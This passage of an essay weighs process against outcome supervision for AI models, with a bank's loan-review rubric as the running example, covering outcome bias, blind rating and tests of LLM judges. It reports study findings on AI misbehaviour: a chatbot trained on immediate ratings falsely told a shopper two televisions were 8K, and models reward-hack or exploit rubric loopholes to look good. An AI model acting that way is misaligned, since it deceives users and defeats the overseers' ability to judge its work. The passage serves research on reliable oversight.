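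They consider how well the fitted rewards predict the performance of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √[C × log(|R|/δ) / n]

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of reward rules the method considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the old data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new policy takes that action in that situation and how often the old data contain it. If the new policy takes some step in half its attempts and the data contain it in one attempt out of twenty, C is at least 10.

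The amount of data needed with step rewards also depends on C, so having only total rewards multiplies that amount by at most a power of H, the number of steps. This is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means. The factor can still be large, because with C fixed, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on the number of attempts by eight.

Surprisingly, the result requires good coverage only of single steps, even though coverage of whole attempts can be far worse. Suppose an attempt has ten steps with two options each, and the old data came from random choices. A policy that always picks the first option makes each choice twice as often as it appears in the data, and produces the full sequence 1,024 times as often. But for a language model, the "situation" usually includes all the text so far, so the last situation and step together make up the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues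 acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same. The guarantee can be very weak in that case, whichever kind of supervision the developer uses.

The fitted rewards also don't have to be right for each step. If they overrate every possible opening by 0.3 and underrate every ending by 0.3, the totals are still correct and training still favours the best policy. But the scores would mislead anyone who used them to judge individual steps.

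Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards calculated by finishing the attempt from each step. The soft Monte Carlo label estimates the step's Q-value, which is the expected result if the model takes that step and then continues as usual. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected result before the step, so it measures how much the step helped or hurt.

Suppose a two-step task can begin with X or Y. The current model succeeds 40% of the time overall, 60% after X and 20% after Y. The best second step would raise success to 70% after X and 100% after Y.

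| First step | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | Success with the best second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 70% |
| Y | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 100% |

Training on the Q-values would favour X, the worse choice. The advantages add up to the final chance of success minus the original 40%, so they favour Y. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function gives the same best policy as the true reward, and that training on an estimate of that function works if the estimate is accurate enough. They also give an example in which training on Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

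Both results assume that the outcome is the true goal, because the theorem defines the recorded total as the sum of the true step rewards. If the bank used first-year repayment as the total, the method would estimate each step's contribution to first-year repayment, and more data would only make those estimates more precise.

The theorem also uses a narrow definition of process supervision, in which the supervisor reports each step's share of the same total. A loan officer who judges whether a step is sound may report something the total leaves out. The bank therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether it needs the officer.

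### Showing raters what happened next

The reward can also depend on what outcome the rater expects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice straight after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, partly from what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings can therefore reward flattery and false promises. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and a chatbot trained this way claimed that two of the models had that resolution when neither did.

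Liang and colleagues had a simulated customer choose a product, and another language model then simulated the consequences, such as finding out that the television isn't 8K. The rater scored the chatbot's advice only after seeing these consequences. The chatbot's promises don't affect the simulated facts, so the chatbot can't raise its score by raising expectations. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

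The models were trained with simulated raters, then tested on 200 people. "True utility" was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Training | Rating before learning the facts (1–5) | Rating afterwards (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
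| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who hadn't yet learned the facts rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. The experiment was an easy case for hindsight because each person had a stated requirement that the product either met or didn't. The improvement was much smaller on a separate test of how often models give in to a user's opinion. The hindsight model gave in 66.7% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the model trained on immediate feedback and 68.5% for the untrained model.

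People who fear multi-step reward hacking can reply, following the reasoning behind MONA, that even simulated consequences can reward a model for arranging results that look good. If the bank simulated only the first year of each loan for its officers, payment holidays would look excellent. Liang and colleagues' argument covers a chatbot that misleads the rater, but not a simulation that stops too early. They accept that long, multi-stage tasks will need better simulations.

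But MONA's approval in advance still gives the model the incentive to impress the overseer that hindsight was meant to remove. Flattery is probably the greater danger for a shopping chatbot that answers a question about a television, and a simulator can easily supply the missing fact. An agent that manages a loan for several years has many more chances to arrange a good-looking result, so approval in advance seems safer there, despite the risk of flattery.

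The bank faces a similar trade-off when it decides whether to check its rubric against repayments. The check could expose the model that mentions two house moves but leaves out the second mortgage, because more of the borrowers in such cases would default. But it would also favour the payment holiday and ignore whether the loan is good for the borrower. The check is worthwhile if the officers' mistakes are worse than those in the repayment record, or if someone at the bank can recognise the record's mistakes once they appear in the rubric.

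## Judging reasoning without knowing how it turned out

A bank can also have people score each review before they know what happened to the loan, and check repayments only once the scores are final, so that the repayments can't influence the scores. How much this helps depends on how much knowing the result distorts people's judgment, and on where their standards came from.

### The same decision with a different ending

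Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though those seven had also shown the bias.

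A bad result can be reasonable evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey therefore gave the students all the relevant probabilities, and in another experiment they used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, students still rated the decision to gamble about 10 points higher when the gamble won.

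Outcome bias can lead people to prefer the worse decision-maker. In another experiment, students imagined a classmate betting on red for both of them, first with a deck of unknown composition and then with an ordinary one. A loss suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, so switching decks makes sense after a loss but not after a win. Yet when the classmate won both bets, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

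Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people, showing each person only one ending per case. Good outcomes raised ratings of the decisions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still about 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

Experts' judgments can also shift with the outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Then 112 practising anaesthesiologists judged the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury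 was changed to a temporary one.

Evaluators who are asked to comment on the process can still be influenced by knowing the outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Most of their feedback was about process, but they made more criticisms when the patient had done badly. Journal reviewers showed a similar bias in an experiment summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Each read one of two versions of an invented trial that differed only in whether the treatment worked. When it hadn't worked, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors and scored the methods section 7.53. When it had, they found 0.41 errors and scored the identical section 8.24. A loan officer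 who knows that a borrower defaulted will probably find more wrong with the credit review.

Language models that judge other models' work have a related fault. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it as "fallacy oversight", or attending to the final answer and ignoring a flawed step in the reasoning. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, but the same argument would wrongly imply that 3.1 is larger than 3.25.

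### Holding people to account for how they think

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people expect others to judge their reasoning. Under process accountability, people must justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the early research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked, among other things, whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The same question applies to a model trained on its written reasoning.

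*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it made people's probability judgments better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. But in most of these experiments, people didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Patil and colleagues suspect that once an organisation reveals its preferred procedures, people may simply conform to them. A model that receives thousands of rubric scores is much more like an employee who knows those procedures than a participant in these experiments. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical.

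Process accountability has also failed to help in some experiments. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that it improved judgment in simpler tasks but not in more complex ones. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from four visible features. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy. Most people in the control group seemed to compare each bug with ones they remembered. People who did this were more accurate than those who worked from rules, even though comparing from memory may not produce steps that anyone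 can inspect.

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to the bank's situation. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be scored on process, on accuracy, or on both equally. Over ten months, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Half of the process score came from four habits, including updating forecasts often and putting links in written explanations. The researchers chose these habits because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, so this half of the score was validated against outcomes. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the explanations.

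Chang, Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and measured the squared error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The error was 0.277 for the group scored on accuracy, 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group, and the gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over time. The differences between groups were much smaller for individual forecasters. Deliberate gaming is unlikely to explain the gap, because the forecasters weren't told exactly which habits counted. The setting suited learning from results, since there were many questions and they closed within months, whereas the outcome of a thirty-year mortgage can take decades to learn.

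The explanations provide better evidence for blind judging. According to *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the appendix to the forecasting study, raters gave 105,216 scores to 9,812 explanations without knowing how accurate the writers were. In the researchers' example, the rater scored an explanation more than three months before the question closed. More accurate forecasters tended to get higher ratings. The correlation was modest, at 0.27, but it shows that people can recognise something about good forecasting before the results are in.

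However, raters also gave higher scores to longer explanations. The process group got higher ratings than the group scored on accuracy, largely because its members wrote more and used more concepts from their training, but its forecasts were less accurate. Rewarding people for blind ratings can therefore be a poor choice even when the ratings are informative about them.

### An outcome-blind rating procedure

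Medicine offers a model for judging without the result. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises that an independent panel should review harmful events, using a structured assessment of the care and without learning how the patient fared. A bank could adapt this to its model's loan reviews:

1. The officers write the rubric, with a reason for each item and a description of what earns each score. They then freeze it, before anyone compares the items with repayments.
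2. Someone outside the panel removes the repayment record and anything that hints at it, such as later notes on the file. In mathematics, this person would also hide the correct answer, which the people who labelled steps in the best-known studies could see. If the rater is a language model, names and dates have to go too, because the model may have met the result in its training data.
3. Officers add some reviews of known quality, including polished ones with a serious mistake and short ones that are sound.
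4. Several raters score every review separately, without discussing them.
5. The bank works out how well the raters agree on each item and how they did on the planted reviews, using pass marks it set beforehand.
6. The bank locks the scores and only then reveals the repayments.

The planted reviews matter because a judge can look reliable without being accurate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a small Claude model mark science answers against checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct marks were certain. A standard measure of consistency was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for perfect marks, so it did not reveal the model's errors. Comparing the marks with the answers' known contents, which required no outcomes, showed that the model gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points but almost never overlooked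 a point that was there.

Revealing the repayments at the end can still be useful. If a loan that everyone rated highly goes bad, the officers can look for a fact in the file that they all missed. But to keep the standard independent, the bank should change an item only for a reason that would have convinced the officers without the repayment figures, and then test the new version on fresh reviews.

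### Investment advice rated before the returns

*ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested much of this procedure on investment decisions, where returns can take years to arrive and depend heavily on luck. Four language models each received an hour of cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio and a set of limits, then made trades and explained them. Three leading models scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six items. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and removed dates and events from the price data. Scores were almost the same for a period after the models' training data ended, so there was no sign that the judges remembered what the market did next.

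They measured agreement between each pair of judges with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two judges' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The researchers would publish a finding only if the average over the three pairs reached 0.4, and would abandon it below 0.2. Overall agreement was 0.72, but it was only 0.20 on "constraint awareness", which covers whether an explanation respects the portfolio's limits.

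Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on that item when its wording was vague. The researchers then rewrote the item so that full marks required explicit arithmetic on cash, position size and borrowing. When one judge rescored 120 explanations, Alibaba's Qwen came first. Under the old wording, models had apparently earned more marks for discussing the limits than for calculating whether they had kept to them.

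The planted explanations revealed a larger problem. The judges rightly gave low scores to fifty that were wordy, confident and wrong, which averaged 1.44. The judges agreed with one another, but they also gave nearly the lowest possible score to fifty that were short and correct. These averaged 1.54, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary explanations.

Chang, Zhu and Chen attribute this to a sharp penalty for explanations shorter than about 60 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Length alone is unlikely to be the cause, because in their data 84% of ordinary explanations from Google's Gemini were under 60 tokens, compared with only 3% from GPT-5.5, yet the two models' average scores were within 0.01 of each other. The planted explanations also contained no hedging, and the rubric had an item on handling uncertainty, so the judges may have had some reason to mark them down. If so, the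 rubric differed from the researchers' own view of what a good explanation contains, and it is worth discovering that before any model is trained on the rubric.

The researchers never compared the scores with returns, so the experiment doesn't show that highly rated explanations lead to better investments. They don't accept human experts as the final authority either, because experts face the same wait for results and may also prefer a polished memo. They still regard long-run returns as the eventual test.

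### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof is the clearest example of a standard that doesn't depend on results. The author writes the statement and the argument in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. One rule lets the author conclude B from "A" and "if A then B". To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, the author can write them as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite that as 2(m + n). The checker accepts each line because a rule permits it, regardless of whether similar arguments have succeeded before or anybody expects the theorem to be true.

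A proof checker rejects any proof that contains a Miracle Step, so the difference between process and outcome supervision matters much less for formal proofs. A developer can give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, which looks like pure outcome supervision, but the model can earn the reward only if every step is valid. The checker doesn't check any informal thinking the model did to find the proof, so that thinking remains unsupervised.

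A valid proof may also prove the wrong thing. Suppose a developer who wants a program that sorts lists asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and no checker can detect that this requirement is missing. Similarly, if the assumptions contradict each other, every statement follows from them. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it matches what they meant.

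Outside mathematics and parts of computing, little reasoning has rules like these. In a loan review, a program can confirm that an income of £3,000 less debts of £1,800 leaves £1,200. It can't confirm that the payslips are genuine, that the job will last or that the loan is good for the borrower. Developers can sometimes turn part of a vague item into a calculation, as ValueBlindBench did with the portfolio limits, but the rest still needs judgment.

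### Where experts get their standards

A sceptic can object that even when the result is hidden, outcomes still set the standard indirectly, because earlier results shaped the criteria. The loan officer doesn't know how this loan turned out, but learned to judge loans from hundreds of earlier ones whose results were known. Similarly, the raters in the forecasting experiment never saw the writers' accuracy, but they judged explanations partly by how well the writers applied a training course that had a record of improving accuracy.

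The objection is partly right, but it conflates two uses of outcomes that Baron and Hershey distinguish. Drawing cards from an unknown deck is a good way to learn how many are red, and that knowledge should affect later bets, but it doesn't make an earlier bet wiser or more foolish. Blind judging lets officers use what they learned from many past loans while preventing them from grading a decision by how it happened to turn out.

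An officer's experience is usually broader than one bank's repayment record. If an officer has learned from ten lenders whose records have unrelated faults, averaging over them cuts the variance due to those faults to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce a fault that all ten share, such as giving too much weight to the first year. Some standards don't depend on results. For example, counting the same salary twice is a mistake even if the borrower repays the loan in full.

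Some evidence suggests that experts' verdicts are more than forecasts of results. RAND's *Appropriateness of Care* describes eight physicians who judged when endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery, was appropriate. They also estimated how patients would fare with and without it in 45 clinical situations, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate when the operation was worthwhile. The physicians' verdicts correlated significantly and positively with these calculations for only two of the eight. This is hardly reassuring, because verdicts can also be independent of expected results if they are inconsistent, but it does suggest that the objection overstates how directly experts' standards follow from outcomes.

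Independence is therefore a matter of degree. The forty items the bank's officers first wrote are more independent of its repayment record than the twelve that remained, even though the officers had learned from repayments too.

### Reasoning the judge can't follow

Blind judging also requires judges who can recognise good reasoning. If a model reasons better than its judges, they may mark down its best work, and if they don't know the result, nothing prompts them to reconsider. In the experiment with the invented bugs, many people judged well by a method that is hard to describe step by step, and an advanced model might do the same.

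One reply is that checking is often easier than discovering. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A proof checker can even verify proofs it could never have found. The reply is much weaker when the hard part is seeing why a step is worth taking. In Byrnes's aeroplane example, an overseer can understand a question about bolts and still not know whether it is worth investigating.

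A bank can plant mistakes to find out where its raters' ability ends. If the raters catch nine in ten mistakes in simple applications but three in ten in complicated business loans, the bank knows to distrust their scores for the business loans. But the test covers only mistakes somebody could invent, so it may give little warning about reasoning that nobody at the bank can judge. Repayments could offer a clue there. If reviews that the raters scored low keep leading to good loans, the raters should reread them, though they may still be unable to tell whether a better method or an unnoticed payment holiday explains the results.

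## Tests that separate sound reasoning from correct answers

A bank can compare its rubric scores with ratings from people who don't know the result, to check whether a high score means that the reasoning was sound or only that the decision was right. Ordinary data rarely show which, because sound reasoning usually leads to right decisions. The bank has to find or create cases where sound reasoning led to a wrong decision or unsound reasoning led to a right one.

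### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Suppose a bank has its model review 1,000 past borrowers whose history the bank already knows. Officers sort the reviews by whether the reasoning was sound and whether the decision was right. An automatic scorer then approves or rejects the reasoning in each one. The counts are invented.

| Reasoning | Decision | Reviews | Scorer approves | Scorer right about the reasoning |
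|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 560 | 532 | 95% |
| Sound | Wrong | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Unsound | Right | 60 | 54 | 10% |
| Unsound | Wrong | 340 | 17 | 95% |

The scorer's verdict matches the correctness of the decision in 945 reviews and the soundness of the reasoning in 865, but the 100 reviews where soundness and correctness differ show that it is scoring the decision. In those reviews, its verdict matches the soundness of the reasoning only 10 times.

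A scorer that judges the reasoning itself and is right 90% of the time in every row would match the decisions in only 820 reviews, so a bank that chose scorers by their agreement with results would reject it. Comparing both scorers with the officers' ratings might not help much either. In a random sample of 200 reviews, the other scorer would agree with the officers about 86.5% of the time and this one about 90%, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If the bank instead took 50 reviews from each row, the figures would be 52.5% and 90%.

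In mathematics, sound reasoning rarely ends in a wrong answer, because valid steps from true premises lead to true conclusions. The exceptions are mostly slips, such as miscopying the answer. In lending, bad luck can make many sound loan reviews look wrong afterwards, and a scorer based on outcomes will give them lower scores.

Officers also need to agree on what "sound" means before they sort anything. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) assesses whether every step is warranted, whether the reasoning addresses the question, and whether it establishes the answer given. It scores the correctness of the answer separately. For example, every sum in a loan review could be correct for a ten-year loan when the applicant asked for twenty-five years. Each step would be warranted, but the reasoning would not address the applicant's request.

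*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports how leading models do on three of the four combinations. They correctly judged at least 90.5% of valid solutions with right answers and at least 97.4% of invalid solutions with wrong answers. When invalid reasoning came with a right answer, even the strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5, judged only 83.4% of solutions correctly. The models mostly spotted circular reasoning, but all did poorly when part of the reasoning was missing. They could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, so ignorance of the mathematics doesn't explain the failures.

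### Planting an error

A developer who can't find enough of these cases can make them by planting errors in good solutions. The developer then knows where each error is, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the reasoning was sound. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to reasoning about software vulnerabilities, where no reliable labels for reasoning errors exist.

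Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used planted errors to test CoT-Pass@k, a published measure of mathematical reasoning. It counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judging model approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. Three judging models assessed every copy three times. The table shows the percentage of copies that each judge accepted in at least two of its three assessments.

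| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed midway, answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no detectable difference. Changing only the final answer made the two larger judges reject most solutions. They accepted more solutions when the wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though those solutions contained more errors. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning matched the answer. R1-distill, the small judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, also accepted most wrong answers.

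Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check each changed number by hand, so some may have been in asides that didn't affect the argument. They also didn't use any company's most capable model as a judge. Still, these are poor results for a measure meant to check reasoning.

With 64 attempts per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered the share of solved problems by 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 points for a newer one. Newer models may well reason better, but because the judge misses planted errors, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to that.

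A judge can also reject a bad solution for a bad reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives credit for an explanation only if it identifies the planted error. An explanation that just calls the other answer "more accurate" or objects to something else gets no credit. Explanations can also help show why a judge missed an error. In *LogicGraph* (2026), one solution included a conclusion that depended on an uncited rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judging models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

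### Edits that should change the verdict, and edits that shouldn't

A judge that rejects everything will catch every planted error. The bank therefore also needs harmless edits, such as moving a clause or changing the formatting, to check that the verdict stays put. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both:

- invariance = (harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged) / (all harmless edits)
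- responsiveness = (edits to the meaning that change the verdict) / (all edits to the meaning)

A judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0. One that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse scores. Both judges are useless, but each one's two scores would average 0.5, so a single combined score could hide the problem.

Chen and colleagues asked judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. One of their examples is "the method may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim. Saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance makes the claim stronger without widening it.

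Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned it into a verdict. Changing the cut-off can raise responsiveness but lower invariance, so they compared judges at cut-offs where invariance was at least 0.90. On average across seven judges and four domains, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) and changed them after 31.9% of the edits that mattered (responsiveness). Some of the changes in that 31.9% are probably noise, since the judges also changed 5.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits.

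The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561. All seven judges detected wider claims more often than stronger ones, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262 respectively. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report the four domains separately, so the judges may do better in some than in others. The study tests whether judges detect overclaiming, which is only one way for reasoning to be unsound.

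To decide which edits mattered, three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences, and the researchers kept 342. An earlier version of the study used a language model instead, and in one check the model rejected all 12 of the strengthened claims. It identified each change but classified it as unimportant. Filtering with that model would have left only the edits that a model could already recognize as important.

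Some edits meant to be harmless could change a sentence's meaning. Adding "as is well known", for example, adds a claim. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence because annotators disagreed about them so often. The invariance figure therefore covers only changes to formatting, formality and clause order. It might have been lower if it had included changes in length, which can sway judges.

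The bank could make similar edits in an afternoon. Changing the income left after debts from £1,200 to £2,100, without changing the figures used to calculate it, should lower the score. Changing "the payslips suggest a stable income" to "the payslips prove a stable income" should also lower it. Putting the section on debts before the section on income should not change the score.

### Two qualities, each measured in two ways

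Edits show how a judge reacts to particular changes. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which examines ordinary scores instead. It needs at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same quality. Discriminant validity means that measures of different qualities don't agree too closely.

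For the bank, the qualities are soundness and correctness. One panel of officers rates the soundness of the reasoning with the recommendation hidden. Another panel sees the file and the recommendation, but not the reasoning, and rates whether the recommendation is correct. Neither panel knows what happened to the loan. A judging model then scores each review on both qualities.

Suppose soundness and correctness have a correlation of 0.5, and every score has a variance of 1:

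- each expert score = 0.9 × the quality + noise
- each judge score = 0.8 × the quality + 0.4 × general impression + noise

The same general impression affects both of the judge's scores, and it is independent of the two qualities. Multiplying the shared weights, as before, gives a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between the experts' and the judge's soundness scores. The correlation between the judge's two scores is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48. The last row shows what happens if the judge's "soundness" score actually measures correctness.

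| | Experts' soundness | Experts' correctness | Judge's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' correctness | 0.41 | | |
| Judge's correctness | 0.36 | 0.72 | |
| Judge's soundness, as labelled | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Judge's soundness, if it really measures correctness | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, sets out Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. Two methods should agree more closely about the same quality than about different qualities. Their agreement about the same quality should also exceed the correlation between different qualities measured by one method. A score that does measure soundness passes both tests, since 0.72 is higher than 0.36 and 0.48.

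The mislabelled score fails both tests. It correlates 0.36 with the experts' soundness ratings, but 0.72 with their correctness ratings and 0.80 with the judge's own correctness score. Two correctness scores from the judge would also correlate 0.80 if their noise were independent, so the mislabelled score is in effect a second correctness score.

A developer who looked only for convergent validity might be satisfied with 0.36, which is positive and would be statistically significant in any reasonably large sample. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) found that early studies of judging models relied mainly on evidence of convergent validity. It also cites work showing that judges confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

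The result also depends on which reviews are used. In the 1,000 reviews sorted earlier, soundness and correctness have a correlation of 0.79. The mislabelled score would therefore correlate at 0.72 × 0.79, or 0.57, with the experts' soundness ratings, which looks quite good. In a sample with equal numbers from all four rows, its correlation with those ratings would be zero, while a score that really measured soundness would still reach 0.72.

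The methods also have to differ enough for their agreement to be informative. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared 25 models' descriptions of their own habits with ratings of their behaviour. On "responsiveness", the descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by judging models but only 0.18 with human ratings. With 25 models this is only suggestive, but one explanation is that language models share an idea of helpfulness that people don't. Two language models may therefore not be independent methods.

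### Reviewing the items before anyone uses them

Experts can look for some faults in a rubric before it has scored anything. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn several of these checks into numbers. One of them, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975 and measures how many experts consider an item essential:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / (half the panel)

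If four of five experts call an item essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. It runs from −1 to 1.

Their measure of contamination is the share of a rubric's weight on items that have little to do with the task. If 15% of the bank's points are for layout, contamination is 0.15. For coverage, experts say how much each objective should matter (W), then rate how relevant each item is to each objective. Those ratings and the items' weights give the share of attention that each objective actually gets (A). Writing M for the average of W and A,

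coverage = 1 − ½ [Σ W log₂(W/M) + Σ A log₂(A/M)]

where each sum runs over the objectives. Suppose the officers want half the attention on affordability, 30% on whether the documents are reliable and 20% on the borrower's interests. The rubric gives these 70%, 30% and nothing. The two sums are 0.068 and 0.156, so coverage is 1 − 0.112, or about 0.89. That sounds high for a rubric that ignores the borrower's interests completely. The bank should look at the objectives one by one instead of relying on the total.

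To test their measures, Aich and colleagues planted 720 faults in 60 rubrics written by human experts. A simple classifier using 17 measurements identified the main kinds of fault 75% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a leading model that read the rubrics. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was given the change in each measurement from the undamaged rubric. Average relevance can mislead, since merging several items into one raised it but made the rubric worse. The average rose because a merged item touches more of the task.

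They also found that 10 of 48 rubrics gave more weight to items that their panel considered less essential. On average, an answer could fail one of the essential items and keep up to 95% of the score. But the panel was five expert "personas" played by GPT-5.5, while human experts wrote the rubrics. The disagreement is a good reason to ask the human experts about their weights, but it doesn't prove that the weights were wrong.

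More fundamentally, reading an item may not reveal its fault. A panel could well call the item about easy first-year payments essential, because its fault appears only when a model satisfies it with a payment holiday.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) searches for such loopholes directly. One model writes an answer meant to score well on an item while defeating the item's purpose. A judge scores the answer, and a third model, which sees neither the plan nor the score, decides whether the answer defeats the purpose. At first, 46.4% of attempts got a high score and defeated the item's purpose. Rewriting the items, for example by stating what should not earn credit, reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 before and 0.519 after), so it gave almost no sign that the items had become harder to exploit.

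### Using the tests together

A bank that wants its rubric to measure reasoning could use these tests in the following order:

1. Officers write an account of good reasoning about loans and derive the items from it. Other officers review coverage and contamination, with some irrelevant items mixed in to check that they are paying attention. If everyone forgets the borrower's interests, the numbers will look fine.
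2. The bank edits sound reviews, planting errors in some copies and changing only the wording in others. Officers confirm which edits matter. The score should fall on the right item, and the judge's explanation should name the error. Nobody will plant a mistake they haven't thought of.
3. Blind raters score reviews from all four combinations of reasoning and decision, and the bank builds the matrix. Someone else has to pick these reviews, because picking them requires knowing the results. The raters can still miss reasoning they don't understand, and they may have learned the same bad habits as the officers who wrote the items.
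4. Officers rewrite the items that failed, try to exploit the new versions and test them on fresh reviews. They should look at errors item by item. In Zhu's experiment, five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Repeated repairs can fit a rubric to its tests, so the bank should save one set of edits for the end.
5. The bank freezes the rubric and trains the model, then repeats the edits and the blind ratings on the trained model's own reviews.
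6. Only then does the bank compare scores with repayments, using alarm levels it set in advance.

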